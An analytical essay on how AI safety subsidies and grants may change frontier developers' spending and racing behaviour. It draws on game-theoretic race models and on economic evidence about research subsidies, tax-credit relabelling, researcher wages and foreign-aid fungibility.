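A company with rivals can lose its market by waiting, so it may respond to safety work differently from a lab on its own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs during a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to devote to capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. Finishing the takeoff early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Delay helps because safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later stage less dangerous.

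A lab in this race accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 0.083. If one rule bound all the labs to the same pace, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. Nearly all of the difference arises because a lab that slows down alone is less likely to win the prize, whereas a common delay leaves every lab's chances unchanged. Each lab also counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.

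In Gan's main scenario, racing labs put half their compute into capability research, finish the takeoff in 18 months, and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose the 50% share. He presents the figures as a scenario, not as estimates of real risk, but the model can show how labs respond when one thing changes.

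Suppose safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the labs kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But with less danger left to remove, they gain less from each month of waiting, so they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, the faster race offsets 26% to 34% of the gain, far less than the full offset in Trammell's model.

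Restraint probably explains much of the difference. Gan's racing labs are already moving fast and have little caution to give up. Under the common rule, labs put only 0.06% of their compute into capability research, and they nearly quadruple that share, to 0.22%, after the same 25% improvement. The chance of catastrophe still falls, but only from 5.8% to 4.9%. This fits the exchange about meaningful restraint, because the labs that were holding back respond most to safety work.

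In Gan's model, racing labs also speed up when safety research becomes less productive, because they learn little by waiting. If they learn nothing about safety, delay only prolongs exposure to dangerous systems, so neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

Gan holds each lab's safety share fixed, so his labs can't cut their own research in response to outside research. Any such cut would come on top of the 26% to 34%. He also leaves out customer revenue, which gives real companies a reason to keep some compute away from research.

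A related model supports the view that compensation is usually partial. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents an interactive model, built with the political scientist Robert Trager, of companies that trade safety against performance. In its opening example, researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and share it with every company and government. The breakthrough can raise total risk in some scenarios, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and the result very unlikely in practice. Companies compensate less when they operate close to the limit of what they can build. If the safety breakthrough also helped researchers build stronger systems, this capability spillover could restore some of the compensation.

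Adding competitors also raises the risk. In Gan's calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. He holds the danger at any given pace fixed as labs are added, so the increase comes entirely from faster racing. A philanthropist who paid for a new, safety-minded developer would be adding a competitor. But Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that a cautious public developer can improve matters in some environments. The disagreement is partly about whether a newcomer stays cautious once it has to compete, since Gan's added labs race as hard as the others.

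Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also study what happens when every firm has more resources, as when a government subsidizes the whole industry. In their model, artificial general intelligence always arrives sooner. Whether the extra resources raise or lower the risk of disaster on arrival depends on whether the market exceeds a critical size, beyond which firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

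Competition can also increase safety investment. Tsoy finds that it generally does so among firms that build products on a provider's model. In Tsoy's model, safety reduces each firm's own costs, and there is no prize for finishing first. A funder worried about chatbots that give bad advice may therefore want more competition in the same industry where a funder worried about catastrophe wants less.

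### Making compute cheaper

Some subsidies give developers compute instead of knowledge, and in a race the two can have different effects. Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Trager study cheaper compute in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, each lab buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance is *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β, where *X*ₚ is the compute spent on performance, *B* is the lab's productivity, and β is how strongly performance responds to more compute. Safety is *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ), where *X*ₛ is the compute spent on safety, *A* and α play the same roles as *B* and β, and θ is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable.

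A lab's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. A lab's safety level *s* is the odds that the lab doesn't cause a disaster, so *s* = 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. In the main version any lab can cause a disaster, so if two labs each have an 80% chance of not causing one, the chance that neither does is 64%. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and every lab suffers a loss if there is one. Each lab also pays for its compute.

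When the labs are identical, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. This is because doubling all of a lab's compute without changing how it is divided multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ), which is less than 1 when θ is greater than α/β. The paper's introduction states the condition the other way round, but the abstract, formal claim and calculations agree with the version given here.

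Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that quadrupling compute doubles performance. If θ = 1.5, doubling compute multiplies safety by 0.84. Odds of 4 to 1 against disaster fall to about 3.4 to 1, and the chance that two such labs both avoid disaster falls from 64% to 59%. If θ = 0.5, doubling compute multiplies safety by 1.19, the odds improve to about 4.8 to 1, and the chance that both labs avoid disaster rises to 68%. The results differ because safety work keeps up with performance only in the second case.

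This result applies to donated compute. If a developer treats all its chips as one pool, chips donated for safety amount to a general discount, which improves safety only if θ is low enough. Little is known about θ. Jensen and his co-authors cite an experiment in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly as language models grew. This is mildly encouraging, but those models were much weaker than today's. The researchers couldn't solve their own model exactly, so they computed its outcomes for many combinations of parameter values and describe their claims as robust observations, not mathematical theorems.

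### Whom to subsidize in a race

A funder might try to end the race by giving one lab an enormous advantage. In the model, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100% as one lab's compute becomes almost free, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can focus on safety. A smaller subsidy can make things worse, since a rival that has fallen slightly behind may neglect safety to catch up. The result also depends on the prize having a fixed size. A lab that wants more powerful AI for its own sake would keep spending on performance after its rivals dropped out. A funder who succeeded would also create a monopoly over a very powerful technology, a drawback the model leaves out.

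With an ordinary budget, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain-language summary, generally favours subsidizing a leader over a laggard, because helping the leader takes some pressure off it, while helping the laggard makes the race closer. The advice depends on θ, which measures how much harder safety gets as performance improves. In one set of simulations, one lab is twice as productive as the other and the subsidy halves a lab's price for compute. When θ is high, giving no subsidy is safest. When θ is moderate, subsidizing only the leader is best. When θ is low and any lab can cause a disaster, helping the laggard is better than helping the leader, because a wider gap would push the laggard to neglect safety.

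A funder could instead subsidize the lab that cares most about safety, but whether this helps depends on what caring means. If it means believing that safety is hard to achieve, the subsidy works when the rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. The same subsidy can reduce safety if the rival is only a little more optimistic than the subsidized lab.

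A lab can also be more cautious because it fears a disaster more. In many of the simulations, it is then better to subsidize the less cautious lab. In *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen raises the price of compute for one lab at a time. With α, β and θ all at 0.5, the outcome is safer when the cautious lab pays the higher price than when the less cautious lab does, because the cautious lab doesn't cut corners as much when it falls behind. The same holds at θ = 1.5, and even when the cautious lab is also better at producing safety.

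Jensen says he isn't completely sure what drives this result, but he suspects the assumption that any lab can cause a disaster, even one that has lost the race. In an earlier racing model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, only the leading lab can cause a disaster, and a lab that knows it can't win gives up, so giving the cautious lab an advantage would be more attractive. Jensen's model also covers only one round of competition. A funder who kept rewarding the most reckless lab would give every lab a reason to look reckless.

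### Subsidies with conditions

The same three researchers also compared ways of attaching conditions to the money, which Jensen summarizes in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*. One scheme gives labs a discount on inputs to safety research only. In another, an auditor examines each lab's spending plans, and all of the lab's spending is subsidized if the plans will meet a set level of safety. The third uses the same kind of audit but penalizes labs that fail instead of subsidizing those that pass. All three generally improve safety more than giving labs compute to use as they like. Certified subsidies and penalties can achieve significantly more safety than the safety-only discount, both in total and per dollar.

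Part of the reason is that a lab qualifies for the certified subsidy only if it will meet the target after receiving the money, so it can't win support for its good record and then relax. The offer is also open to every lab, so it doesn't provoke a reckless competitor the way a gift to a cautious lab can.

An invented example shows how the costs differ. Two labs each choose between a careful and a hasty strategy, and the table gives a lab's profit in billions of dollars.

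| A lab's profit ($bn) | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 3 |
| Hasty, no penalty | 13 | 6 |
| Hasty, $2bn penalty | 11 | 4 |
| Hasty, $4bn penalty | 9 | 2 |

With no penalty, each lab earns $3bn more by being hasty, whatever the other does. So both are hasty and earn $6bn each, although they would earn $10bn each if both were careful. A $4bn penalty makes being careful the better choice whatever the other lab does, so both are careful and neither pays the penalty. A $2bn penalty is too small to change their behaviour and leaves them with $4bn each. Jensen therefore suggests that labs might prefer severe penalties to mild ones.

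A certified subsidy has to pay each careful lab a little over $3bn to produce the same result. If a careful lab spends $5bn on safety and a hasty lab $1bn, the safety-only discount has to cover more than 75% of the safety bill to close the gap, which costs at least $3.75bn per careful lab. The additional $0.75bn pays for safety work that even a hasty lab would have done.

The advantage of certification disappears if the auditor can't tell whether a lab is safe. Certification requires a measure of safety that companies can't easily game, whereas subsidizing safety spending requires only accurate invoices. The certified subsidy also covers capability spending, so it could widen the dollar gap between capabilities and safety even as it holds labs to a standard. That would be a good trade only if the standard were high enough to prevent a catastrophe.

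Current proposals combine these approaches. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recommends tax credits for safety research, which resemble the safety-only discount. It also recommends government purchasing that favours systems with verified safety, which is closer to certification. Jensen's ranking suggests giving purchasing more weight, provided that verification works.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. Gan points out that it also doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. When he makes every lab in his model devote 25% of its compute to safety, five times the baseline, the labs put all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common speed limit, it falls to about 4%. In the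 model, then, more safety work reduces the risk considerably even in a race, but slowing down reduces it much more.

### When labs differ

All of these models treat a lab as a single decision-maker that weighs costs and benefits. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* questions a similar assumption, that developers choose safety measures according to how much safety each one provides for its cost. A real company might adopt a measure because a senior employee insists on it, or reject an inexpensive one because nobody has time to install it. Such a company wouldn't necessarily respond to better safety research by taking a calculated amount of extra risk. It might take none, or far too much because an executive misread a reassuring paper.

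The reader who raised the question of restraint also argued that the greatest danger comes from whichever developer most underestimates the risk, because that developer will continue when the others stop. Much technical safety research helps people agree on how dangerous AI systems are and how well safeguards work, so it could reduce risk even if labs fully offset other safety work.

Safety research can also affect developers unequally. One argument in online discussions of safety funding is that without regulation, cautious labs adopt new safeguards that slow them down, while reckless labs ignore the safeguards and take the lead. More safety research would then make a reckless lab more likely to lead. The argument holds only if safeguards are burdensome enough to make a lab fall behind, and its proponent admits that this may be its weakest premise. Customers may also prefer the safer product,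 which would make up for the burden of the safeguards.

Gan offers some evidence that rivals don't always speed up when one lab slows down. In his main scenario, the other labs don't respond to a small slowdown, and they slow down partway in response to a larger one. They speed up only if the commercial prize is small compared with what each lab would keep anyway. Either way, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule covering all of them.

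Uneven adoption of safeguards wastes much of their benefit, even if it doesn't change which lab leads. Suppose a cautious lab has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster and a reckless lab has a 50% chance, so the chance that both avoid one is 45%. A safeguard that raises the cautious lab's chance to 99% raises the joint chance to just under 50%, while one that raises the reckless lab's chance to 60% raises it to 54%. Funders should therefore ask which safeguards the least interested developer would install. This favours methods that are cheap, easy to add and unlikely to slow a model down. Safeguards that put a real burden on developers need a rule or a payment to reach those who would otherwise skip them.

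## Measured effects of research subsidies on companies

For decades, economists have measured how companies change their own research spending when they receive public subsidies, which the budget models can only assume. None of the main studies covers AI safety. The $10bn developer in the invented example had a displacement rate of 0.95, while estimates for real companies range from about one to well below zero. A negative rate means that companies spent more of their own money after the subsidy.

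### Grants to small companies

The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) requires American federal agencies with large research budgets to reserve part of that money for small companies. By 2000 the share was 2.5%, or more than $1bn a year. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, examined whether the programme led the companies to do more research.

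Comparing companies that won grants with those that didn't can't show whether grants increase research, because companies that already do a lot of research win more grants. Wallsten therefore used the size of each agency's Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) budget, which affects a company's chance of winning but has nothing to do with its own plans. Agencies have to spend the whole amount, so a company that can apply to an agency with a large budget should win more awards than an equally good company that can't.

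Wallsten's sample was 513 companies that applied between 1990 and 1992 for Phase II awards, which pay for development after an initial research stage. Only listed companies have to publish their research spending, so the result on research spending comes from 81 observations. *The R&D Boondoggle*, his shorter account for general readers, reports that each award was worth about $500,000 and was associated with a fall of about $530,000 in the company's own research spending, a displacement rate of about 1.06. The awards had no effect on employment.

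With so few observations, the estimate is very imprecise. Wallsten's published statistics imply a 95% range of roughly $80,000 to $980,000 per award, or a displacement rate between 0.16 and nearly 2. The data therefore suggest some displacement but can't show whether it was small or complete. Agency budgets may also be related to companies' research spending for reasons other than the grants. For example, if companies that applied to the Defense Department were cutting research anyway as the Cold War ended, the estimate could include cuts that the grants didn't cause.

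Wallsten blames the way officials chose projects. The guidelines told them to look for technical merit and commercial potential, which private investors also look for, so they tended to pick projects that companies would have paid for themselves. Government auditors pushed them in the same direction. When the auditors found that fewer of the Defense Department's projects reached the market, they asked whether the department should give more weight to commercialisation. An AI safety funder could make the same mistake by favouring proposals for research that developers are eager to use.

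Like Wallsten's listed companies, a frontier developer can raise money for a project it wants. But his companies received the money themselves, whereas most safety grants go to non-profits and universities. Those grants displace a developer's spending only if someone at the company notices the outside work, trusts it and decides not to duplicate it. Because this effect is less direct than that of a payment to the company, Wallsten's estimate is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle for grants to outsiders.

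### Winners and near-winners

Wallsten suggested that agencies publish the names of applicants who narrowly missed an award. If those projects found private money, the winners could probably have found it too. Sabrina Howell later made this kind of comparison for the Department of Energy's part of SBIR. Her 2019 report for the department uses applications and rankings from 1995 to 2013 from two programmes, one on energy efficiency and renewables and the other on fossil energy.

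She uses a regression discontinuity design. Officials rank the applicants and fund those above a line. Companies just above and just below the line should be almost the same apart from the grant, so a jump in later results at the line measures the grant's effect. This is more convincing than Wallsten's method, but it describes only companies near the line, and the strongest applicants might have managed without the money.

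*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an early draft, found that an award raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017), also reports large gains in patents and revenue. The effects were stronger for companies short of cash. Howell concludes that the result probably isn't explained by investors taking the award as a sign of quality.

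The grants Howell found so effective were Phase 1 awards, the smaller ones for early work. In her NBER summary, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, she reports that the larger Phase 2 award had no measurable effect except a small increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners didn't apply for Phase 2, and she found evidence that the weaker prospects were more likely to apply. Wallsten's data were also on second-phase awards. Although their headline results conflict, both studies found that the larger, later grants added little, using different methods and data from mostly different years.

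Howell tracks venture capital, patents, revenue and survival, none of which gives a displacement rate. Her results do show that early grants didn't replace private investment on average, and that a shortage of cash is an important reason why. They apply best to two-person safety start-ups and new research groups, which are often short of cash, unlike developers that can raise billions. A well-known non-profit with several funders looks more like a Phase 2 applicant, since another funder might have supported it anyway.

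Her measures of success also need care when applied to safety research. An energy start-up that raises venture capital has met the programme's goal, but a safety start-up that does so gains investors who expect growth and may prefer a product that makes models more useful to one that makes them less dangerous. A safety funder would want to know what the company worked on afterwards, which patent counts and revenue don't show.

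### Defence research

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied much larger sums. They compared government-funded research with research that companies paid for themselves, using data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual companies in France. Governments may fund industries that are already growing, which would make the two kinds of spending rise together even if neither affected the other. To avoid this problem, the economists used changes in predicted defence research. Military budgets depend largely on wars and foreign policy, so changes in them should be mostly unrelated to an industry's commercial prospects.

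In the working-paper version, Moretti and colleagues report that a 10% increase in government-funded research leads to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research. The estimate has changed between drafts, and ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, gave it as 4.3% in its account of the November 2019 draft. Both figures suggest crowding in, the opposite of crowding out.

These percentages are easy to misread as dollars. Suppose companies in an industry spend $10bn on research and the government adds $2bn. A 10% increase in public money is $200m and a 5% increase in company money is $500m, so each extra public dollar draws in $2.50 from companies. If the government started from $5bn instead, the same percentages would mean $1 from companies for each extra public dollar.

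If a developer spends $10bn in a field where outside funders spend $100m, another $10m from outside would be a 10% increase. The formula would then predict $500m of extra company research, or $50 for every outside dollar, which isn't believable. The estimate comes from settings in which governments pay for a substantial part of the research, so it doesn't show how a company would respond to a subsidy that is tiny compared with its budget.

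The kind of research a subsidy prompts matters too. Moretti and his co-authors measure all privately funded research, whatever its purpose. Suppose that $100m of outside safety work leads the invented developer, which puts 5% of its budget into safety, to spend an extra $100m of its own in the same proportions. Safety research gains $105m in total and capability research gains $95m. Safety's share rises from 5% to 5.9%, but the dollar gap between the two narrows by only $10m. An innovation ministry would welcome this result, but a safety funder would have prompted almost as much capability research as safety research.

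Defence ministries also buy products, so a company may spend its own money on research in the hope of winning a contract later. A philanthropy that funds a paper on deceptive models offers no such prospect. Government purchasing that favoured safe systems would be more like the defence case than a research grant is.

The same study also finds that public research money in one country raises private research in the same industry in other countries. This result bears more directly on grants to outsiders, because the foreign companies didn't get the money and still did more research instead of relying on somebody else's. But a company may do this because it fears that a subsidized rival will overtake it. AI developers have that fear about capabilities, and it is less clear that they have it about safety.

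In *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019) reviewed the evidence on innovation policies and judged that tax credits and direct public funding work best in the short run. Their judgment is about research in general and depends partly on companies reporting their research honestly.

### When the extra research exists only on paper

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found evidence that companies relabelled other costs as research. After 2008 the ordinary tax rate on Chinese company profits was 25%, but companies that the government certified as high-tech under its InnoCom programme paid 15%. To qualify, a company had to spend at least 6% of its sales on research if those sales were below 50m yuan, 4% if they were between 50m and 200m, and 3% if they were higher.

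A hypothetical company has sales of 1bn yuan and a profit of 100m. It spends 25m yuan on research, or 2.5% of sales, and needs another 5m to qualify for a tax saving of 10m. If it spends 5m more on real research, it comes out 5m ahead. If it relabels 5m of travel and office costs as research, it comes out 10m ahead, ignoring the cost of getting the certificate.

Chen and his co-authors looked at tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011 and found spikes in the number of companies, which economists call bunching, at the three thresholds. Without the tax cut, one would expect the number of companies to fall smoothly as research spending rises as a share of sales. Each size group bunched only at its own threshold. Large foreign-owned companies, which had low tax rates of their own before 2008, showed no spike before the reform and a clear one at 3% afterwards. It's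 hard to explain these patterns by anything other than the tax cut.

The spike shows that companies reacted, but not whether they did more research. Chinese accounting makes it possible to check, because it puts research under administrative expenses, together with office salaries, travel and equipment. A company that really does more research has no obvious reason to spend less on those other things, but the other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the thresholds.

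| Company's annual sales | Research threshold, share of sales | Average rise in reported research near the threshold, 2011 | Drop in other administrative expenses, share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50m yuan | 6% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 50m to 200m yuan | 4% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Above 200m yuan | 3% | 25% | 0.8% |

For the largest companies, the drop equaled about a quarter of the research they needed to report. No group showed a drop at the thresholds that applied to the other groups. Companies don't seem to have falsified their sales, the other number in the ratio.

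The raw drop isn't a reliable estimate, because companies choose whether to join the programme. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which companies can either do more research or relabel. They estimate that relabelling accounts for 24.2% of reported research, but acknowledge that some companies may instead have moved money from other activities into research or begun to count research that they had previously missed. Similarly, a developer that counted its safety spending for the first time might find some real safety work that nobody had labelled.

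### Why safety is easier to relabel

It is hard to check even whether subsidized spending goes to research. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, reports that the American tax authorities disallowed between 20% and 30% of the spending that companies claimed for the research tax credit each year. Separating safety research from capability research is harder than separating research from expenses such as travel. Safety and capability research often use the same staff, chips and code, and differ in their purpose and sometimes in what other people later do with the results. A team that trains a model to follow instructions more reliably can describe the work as safety or as product improvement, and both descriptions may be true.

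Relabelling would also be harder to detect than in China, where it reduced another line of the accounts. If an AI developer relabelled capability work as safety research, the only sign would be lower reported capability spending, which may be growing too fast for anyone to notice the difference. Bunching wouldn't help much either. It is visible in China because many companies sit near each threshold, but five or six AI developers are too few to form a smooth distribution against which bunching would stand out.

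Relabelling on the Chinese scale could cancel a subsidy's apparent effect. In the earlier example, paying 20% of a developer's safety bill raised its safety spending from $500m to $625m. If all of the $500m was spent on safety but 24.2% of the $625m was relabelled capability work, actual safety spending would have fallen to about $474m while reported spending rose by 25%. Nobody knows whether developers would relabel this much. They might relabel less because journalists and former employees watch them, or more because the boundary between safety and capability work is vague.

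The Chinese study also suggests a partial remedy for relabeling. An ordinary tax credit works better when companies have little reason to relabel, but when they can relabel easily, a threshold may work better because inspectors can concentrate on the companies that claim to have crossed it. A low threshold or high reward attracts more companies with a strong motive to relabel. Frontier AI has so few companies that inspectors could examine all of them closely, but they would first need a definition of safety research that a company couldn't satisfy by changing a project's title. Proposed tax credits for AI safety would need the same definition.

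### Paying more for the same researchers

A subsidy can fail to increase the amount of safety research even when every dollar goes to real safety research. Romer uses the identity *E* = *N* × *w*, where research spending equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay. If the number of researchers can't grow, extra spending can only raise their pay. He separates this from the usual worry about additionality, which is that companies might cut their own research budgets when they receive a subsidy. Even if they cut nothing, the country could end up with no more research than before.

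In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American survey data on scientists' wages and found that government research spending raises pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He argued that conventional estimates of how well research policy works may be 30% to 50% too high because they ignore this increase in pay.

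Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that Goolsbee's data ran from 1968 to 1994, and that the wage gains went to aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers but not to mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. This makes it unlikely that the result merely reflects rising pay for engineers in general. According to Romer, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy in the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, and Goolsbee's estimates suggest that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%.

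Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a field's spending rises by 10% and its pay by 5%. The field then has about 4.8% more researchers, so around half of the added money has bought extra work. If developers also cut their own spending, with a displacement rate of 0.4, each subsidy dollar would add only 60 cents of spending, which would buy about 30 cents' worth of extra work.

AI safety looks vulnerable to this because funding can grow much faster than people can train. Coefficient Giving alone expects to more than double its giving in 2026. But the field can recruit from the rest of machine learning, where people who already train models can move into safety much faster than a student can become a physicist. The supply of safety researchers is probably more flexible than the supply of Cold War physicists was, though nobody appears to have measured by how much.

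The effect of safety grants also depends on where the recruits come from. Defence spending made electrical engineers more expensive for computer manufacturers, who could then afford less research, and Goolsbee counts this as a loss. If safety grants make machine-learning researchers more expensive for capability teams, a safety funder may count that as a gain. The grants do little good if they attract people from a developer's safety team. They also do some harm to small non-profits that have no grant and must match the higher salaries.

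Romer's answer to the scarcity of scientists is to pay for more of them, through training grants to universities and fellowships for graduate students. Bloom and colleagues also favour policies that increase the supply of skilled people in the long run. This strengthens the case for the training courses and career grants in the safety funders' totals. They fund little research this year, but they may allow later research grants to pay for more research rather than just higher salaries.

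### Buying research labour as compute

Romer considered one way around the wage problem, which is that a subsidy can still increase research when the number of scientists is fixed if companies can easily get more of other inputs, such as computers. He didn't think this justified general research subsidies, because salaries made up most research spending. At American universities, equipment was only 5% to 7% of the total. A government could get researchers more equipment at much lower cost by paying for it directly.

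Compute is a far larger share of spending in AI, so less of a subsidy would go to higher salaries. Suppose a field spends $100m a year and can't hire anyone new, and funders add $10m in the existing proportions. If the field spends $80m on pay and $20m on compute, $8m of the new money raises salaries and $2m buys more compute. If it spends $20m on pay and $80m on compute, only $2m raises salaries and $8m buys more compute. Funders who give compute instead of cash don't pay for higher salaries directly, but a recipient that had planned to buy chips can spend the money it saves on salaries.

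AI agents that write code and run experiments take this further, because funders can buy some of the research labour as compute, and its supply can grow without training more researchers. Chip factories take years to build, so a large rise in demand would push up the price of compute too. But safety funders buy a tiny share of the world's compute, so their purchases should hardly affect its price, whereas they employ, directly or indirectly, a large share of safety researchers.

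The wage effect would shrink but not disappear, because people still have to choose the questions, notice when an experiment is measuring the wrong thing and decide whether to trust an agent's result. If only a few hundred people can do that well for a given problem, cheaper agents make their time more valuable, and funders will bid for it. The amount of extra safety work the money buys then depends on how many agents each person can supervise.

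Buying labour this way also sends money back to developers. Suppose a funder spends $10m on access to a developer's model, and serving it costs the developer $6m. The other $4m is profit. If the developer puts 95% of its resources into capabilities, it would spend $3.8m of that profit on them. Funders can avoid paying the developer by renting chips and running a freely downloadable model, but that model may be weaker.

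Cheaper research labour helps capability research as well as safety research, because developers can use the same agents for both and pay only the running costs. In the example above, a capability team inside the company gets for $6m what the outside safety group buys for $10m. Giving the safety group access at cost would remove this gap. Free access would make the agents cheaper for the safety group than for the capability team, though the developer might then count that access as part of its own safety spending.

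## Measured effects of earmarked aid and charitable grants

A government that receives foreign aid is in much the same position as a developer that receives a safety grant. Both have many uses for their budget, and the donor cares about only one of them. Donors therefore earmark much of their aid for a stated purpose, such as roads or clinics. But as Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop (1998) point out in *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?*, if the government would have built the road anyway, the aid pays for something else.

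Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu (1998), in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, looked for this effect in government accounts from 1971 to 1990. In 14 developing countries, each additional dollar of aid was associated with 95 cents of additional government spending. In a larger group of 38 countries, the increase was only 33 cents, and they conclude that governments used the rest to keep taxes lower. The result depends a good deal on which countries are sampled.

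For the 14 countries, the study also estimated how much of an earmarked loan a government treats as ordinary income. A share of 0 means the whole loan adds to spending on its stated purpose, and a share of 1 means the government spreads the loan across its budget like any other revenue. The share was about 1 for agriculture and 0.65 for energy, but only 0.09 for transport and communication, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for education changed with the data and method, and the health data were too noisy to support a conclusion. The study found no sign that loans ended up in military budgets, which many donors had feared.

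Feyzioglu and colleagues aren't sure why transport loans weren't diverted to other spending. One possibility is that these loans often required the government to pay part of the cost, like the matching grants in the budget models. Another is that transport projects are large and hard to divide, so a government can't easily cut its own contribution.

A donor could try to prevent displacement by requiring the government to spend last year's amount plus the aid. This is difficult in practice, partly because government revenue changes so much from year to year that last year's budget is a poor baseline, and partly because donors often fail to coordinate and some aid never passes through the government's accounts. Last year's budget is also a poor baseline for fast-growing AI developers.

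### Health aid and the argument over it

*Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2010) compared health aid with governments' own health spending in 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. For each dollar of aid that governments received, they spent 43 to 46 cents less of their own money on health. At 43 cents, a donor would have to give about $1.75 to raise health spending by $1. Correcting for the way each year's budget carries over into the next raised the estimated fall in governments' own spending to between $1.01 and $1.14, which would mean that the aid added nothing to total health spending.

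The data behind these estimates are weak. More than a third of the World Health Organization's figures were missing, so Lu and colleagues filled the gaps with statistical estimates. They also had to calculate each government's own spending by subtracting aid from its total health spending. If a ministry spends $100m and aid records show that it received $30m, the subtraction gives $70m of its own money. But if donors paid $10m of that aid straight to foreign experts, the ministry really spent $80m of its own, and the calculation wrongly counts $10m as displaced. Lu and colleagues chose their statistical method partly to limit such errors. *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (Van de Sijpe, 2013) separated aid that passes through government budgets from aid that doesn't, and found less displacement than many earlier studies. Technical cooperation, such as training and expert advice, is the largest part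 of health and education aid, and it displaced little government spending.

David Roodman, then at the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, had a different objection. Countries that spend little on health may attract more aid for that reason, in which case low spending causes aid and not the reverse. Lu and colleagues tried to rule this out with instruments, which are stand-ins for aid that shouldn't respond to current health spending. Their method includes a test of whether the instruments are valid, but the test becomes unreliable when there are too many of them. When Roodman cut the number, the instruments began to fail the test, as he recounts in the center's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012). He accepts that the correlation may be real but thinks nobody has established its cause. He also finds complete displacement hard to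 believe, since it would mean that America's large HIV programme hadn't put any additional people on treatment.

In May 2012 two Stanford physicians, Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid, published another challenge, a reanalysis that attributed the result to a few extreme data points, but they withdrew it the next month. In *Retraction* (2012) they explain that they had run a different model from the one they described, and that the intended model gave results similar to the original. In *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (2013), a reply that Lu co-wrote, Murray, Dieleman and colleagues still held that displacement happens on average. *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (2026) also associates aid that passes through government budgets with lower health spending by those governments. The correlation has therefore held up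 fairly well, but it is still unclear how much of it comes from governments cutting their budgets in response to aid.

Aid to non-governmental organisations showed the opposite pattern in the *Lancet* study. Each dollar was associated with 58 cents to $1.72 of additional government health spending. Lu and colleagues couldn't explain this, and the same doubt about cause applies. In *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, Batniji and Bendavid (2013) add that the effect varies between countries. They cite a study of Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand in which governments raised their own HIV spending as donors gave more. They suggest that displacement is more likely when aid pays for something the government was already funding than when it extends an existing programme.

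### Cheap vaccines and expensive ones

A study of vaccine aid tests this idea better than the country averages can. Gavi, an alliance of public and private donors, buys vaccines for poor countries. At first it accepted only countries whose national income was $1,000 per person or less in 1998. *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2015) compares countries just below that line with countries just above it, much as Howell compared companies on either side of a funding cut-off.

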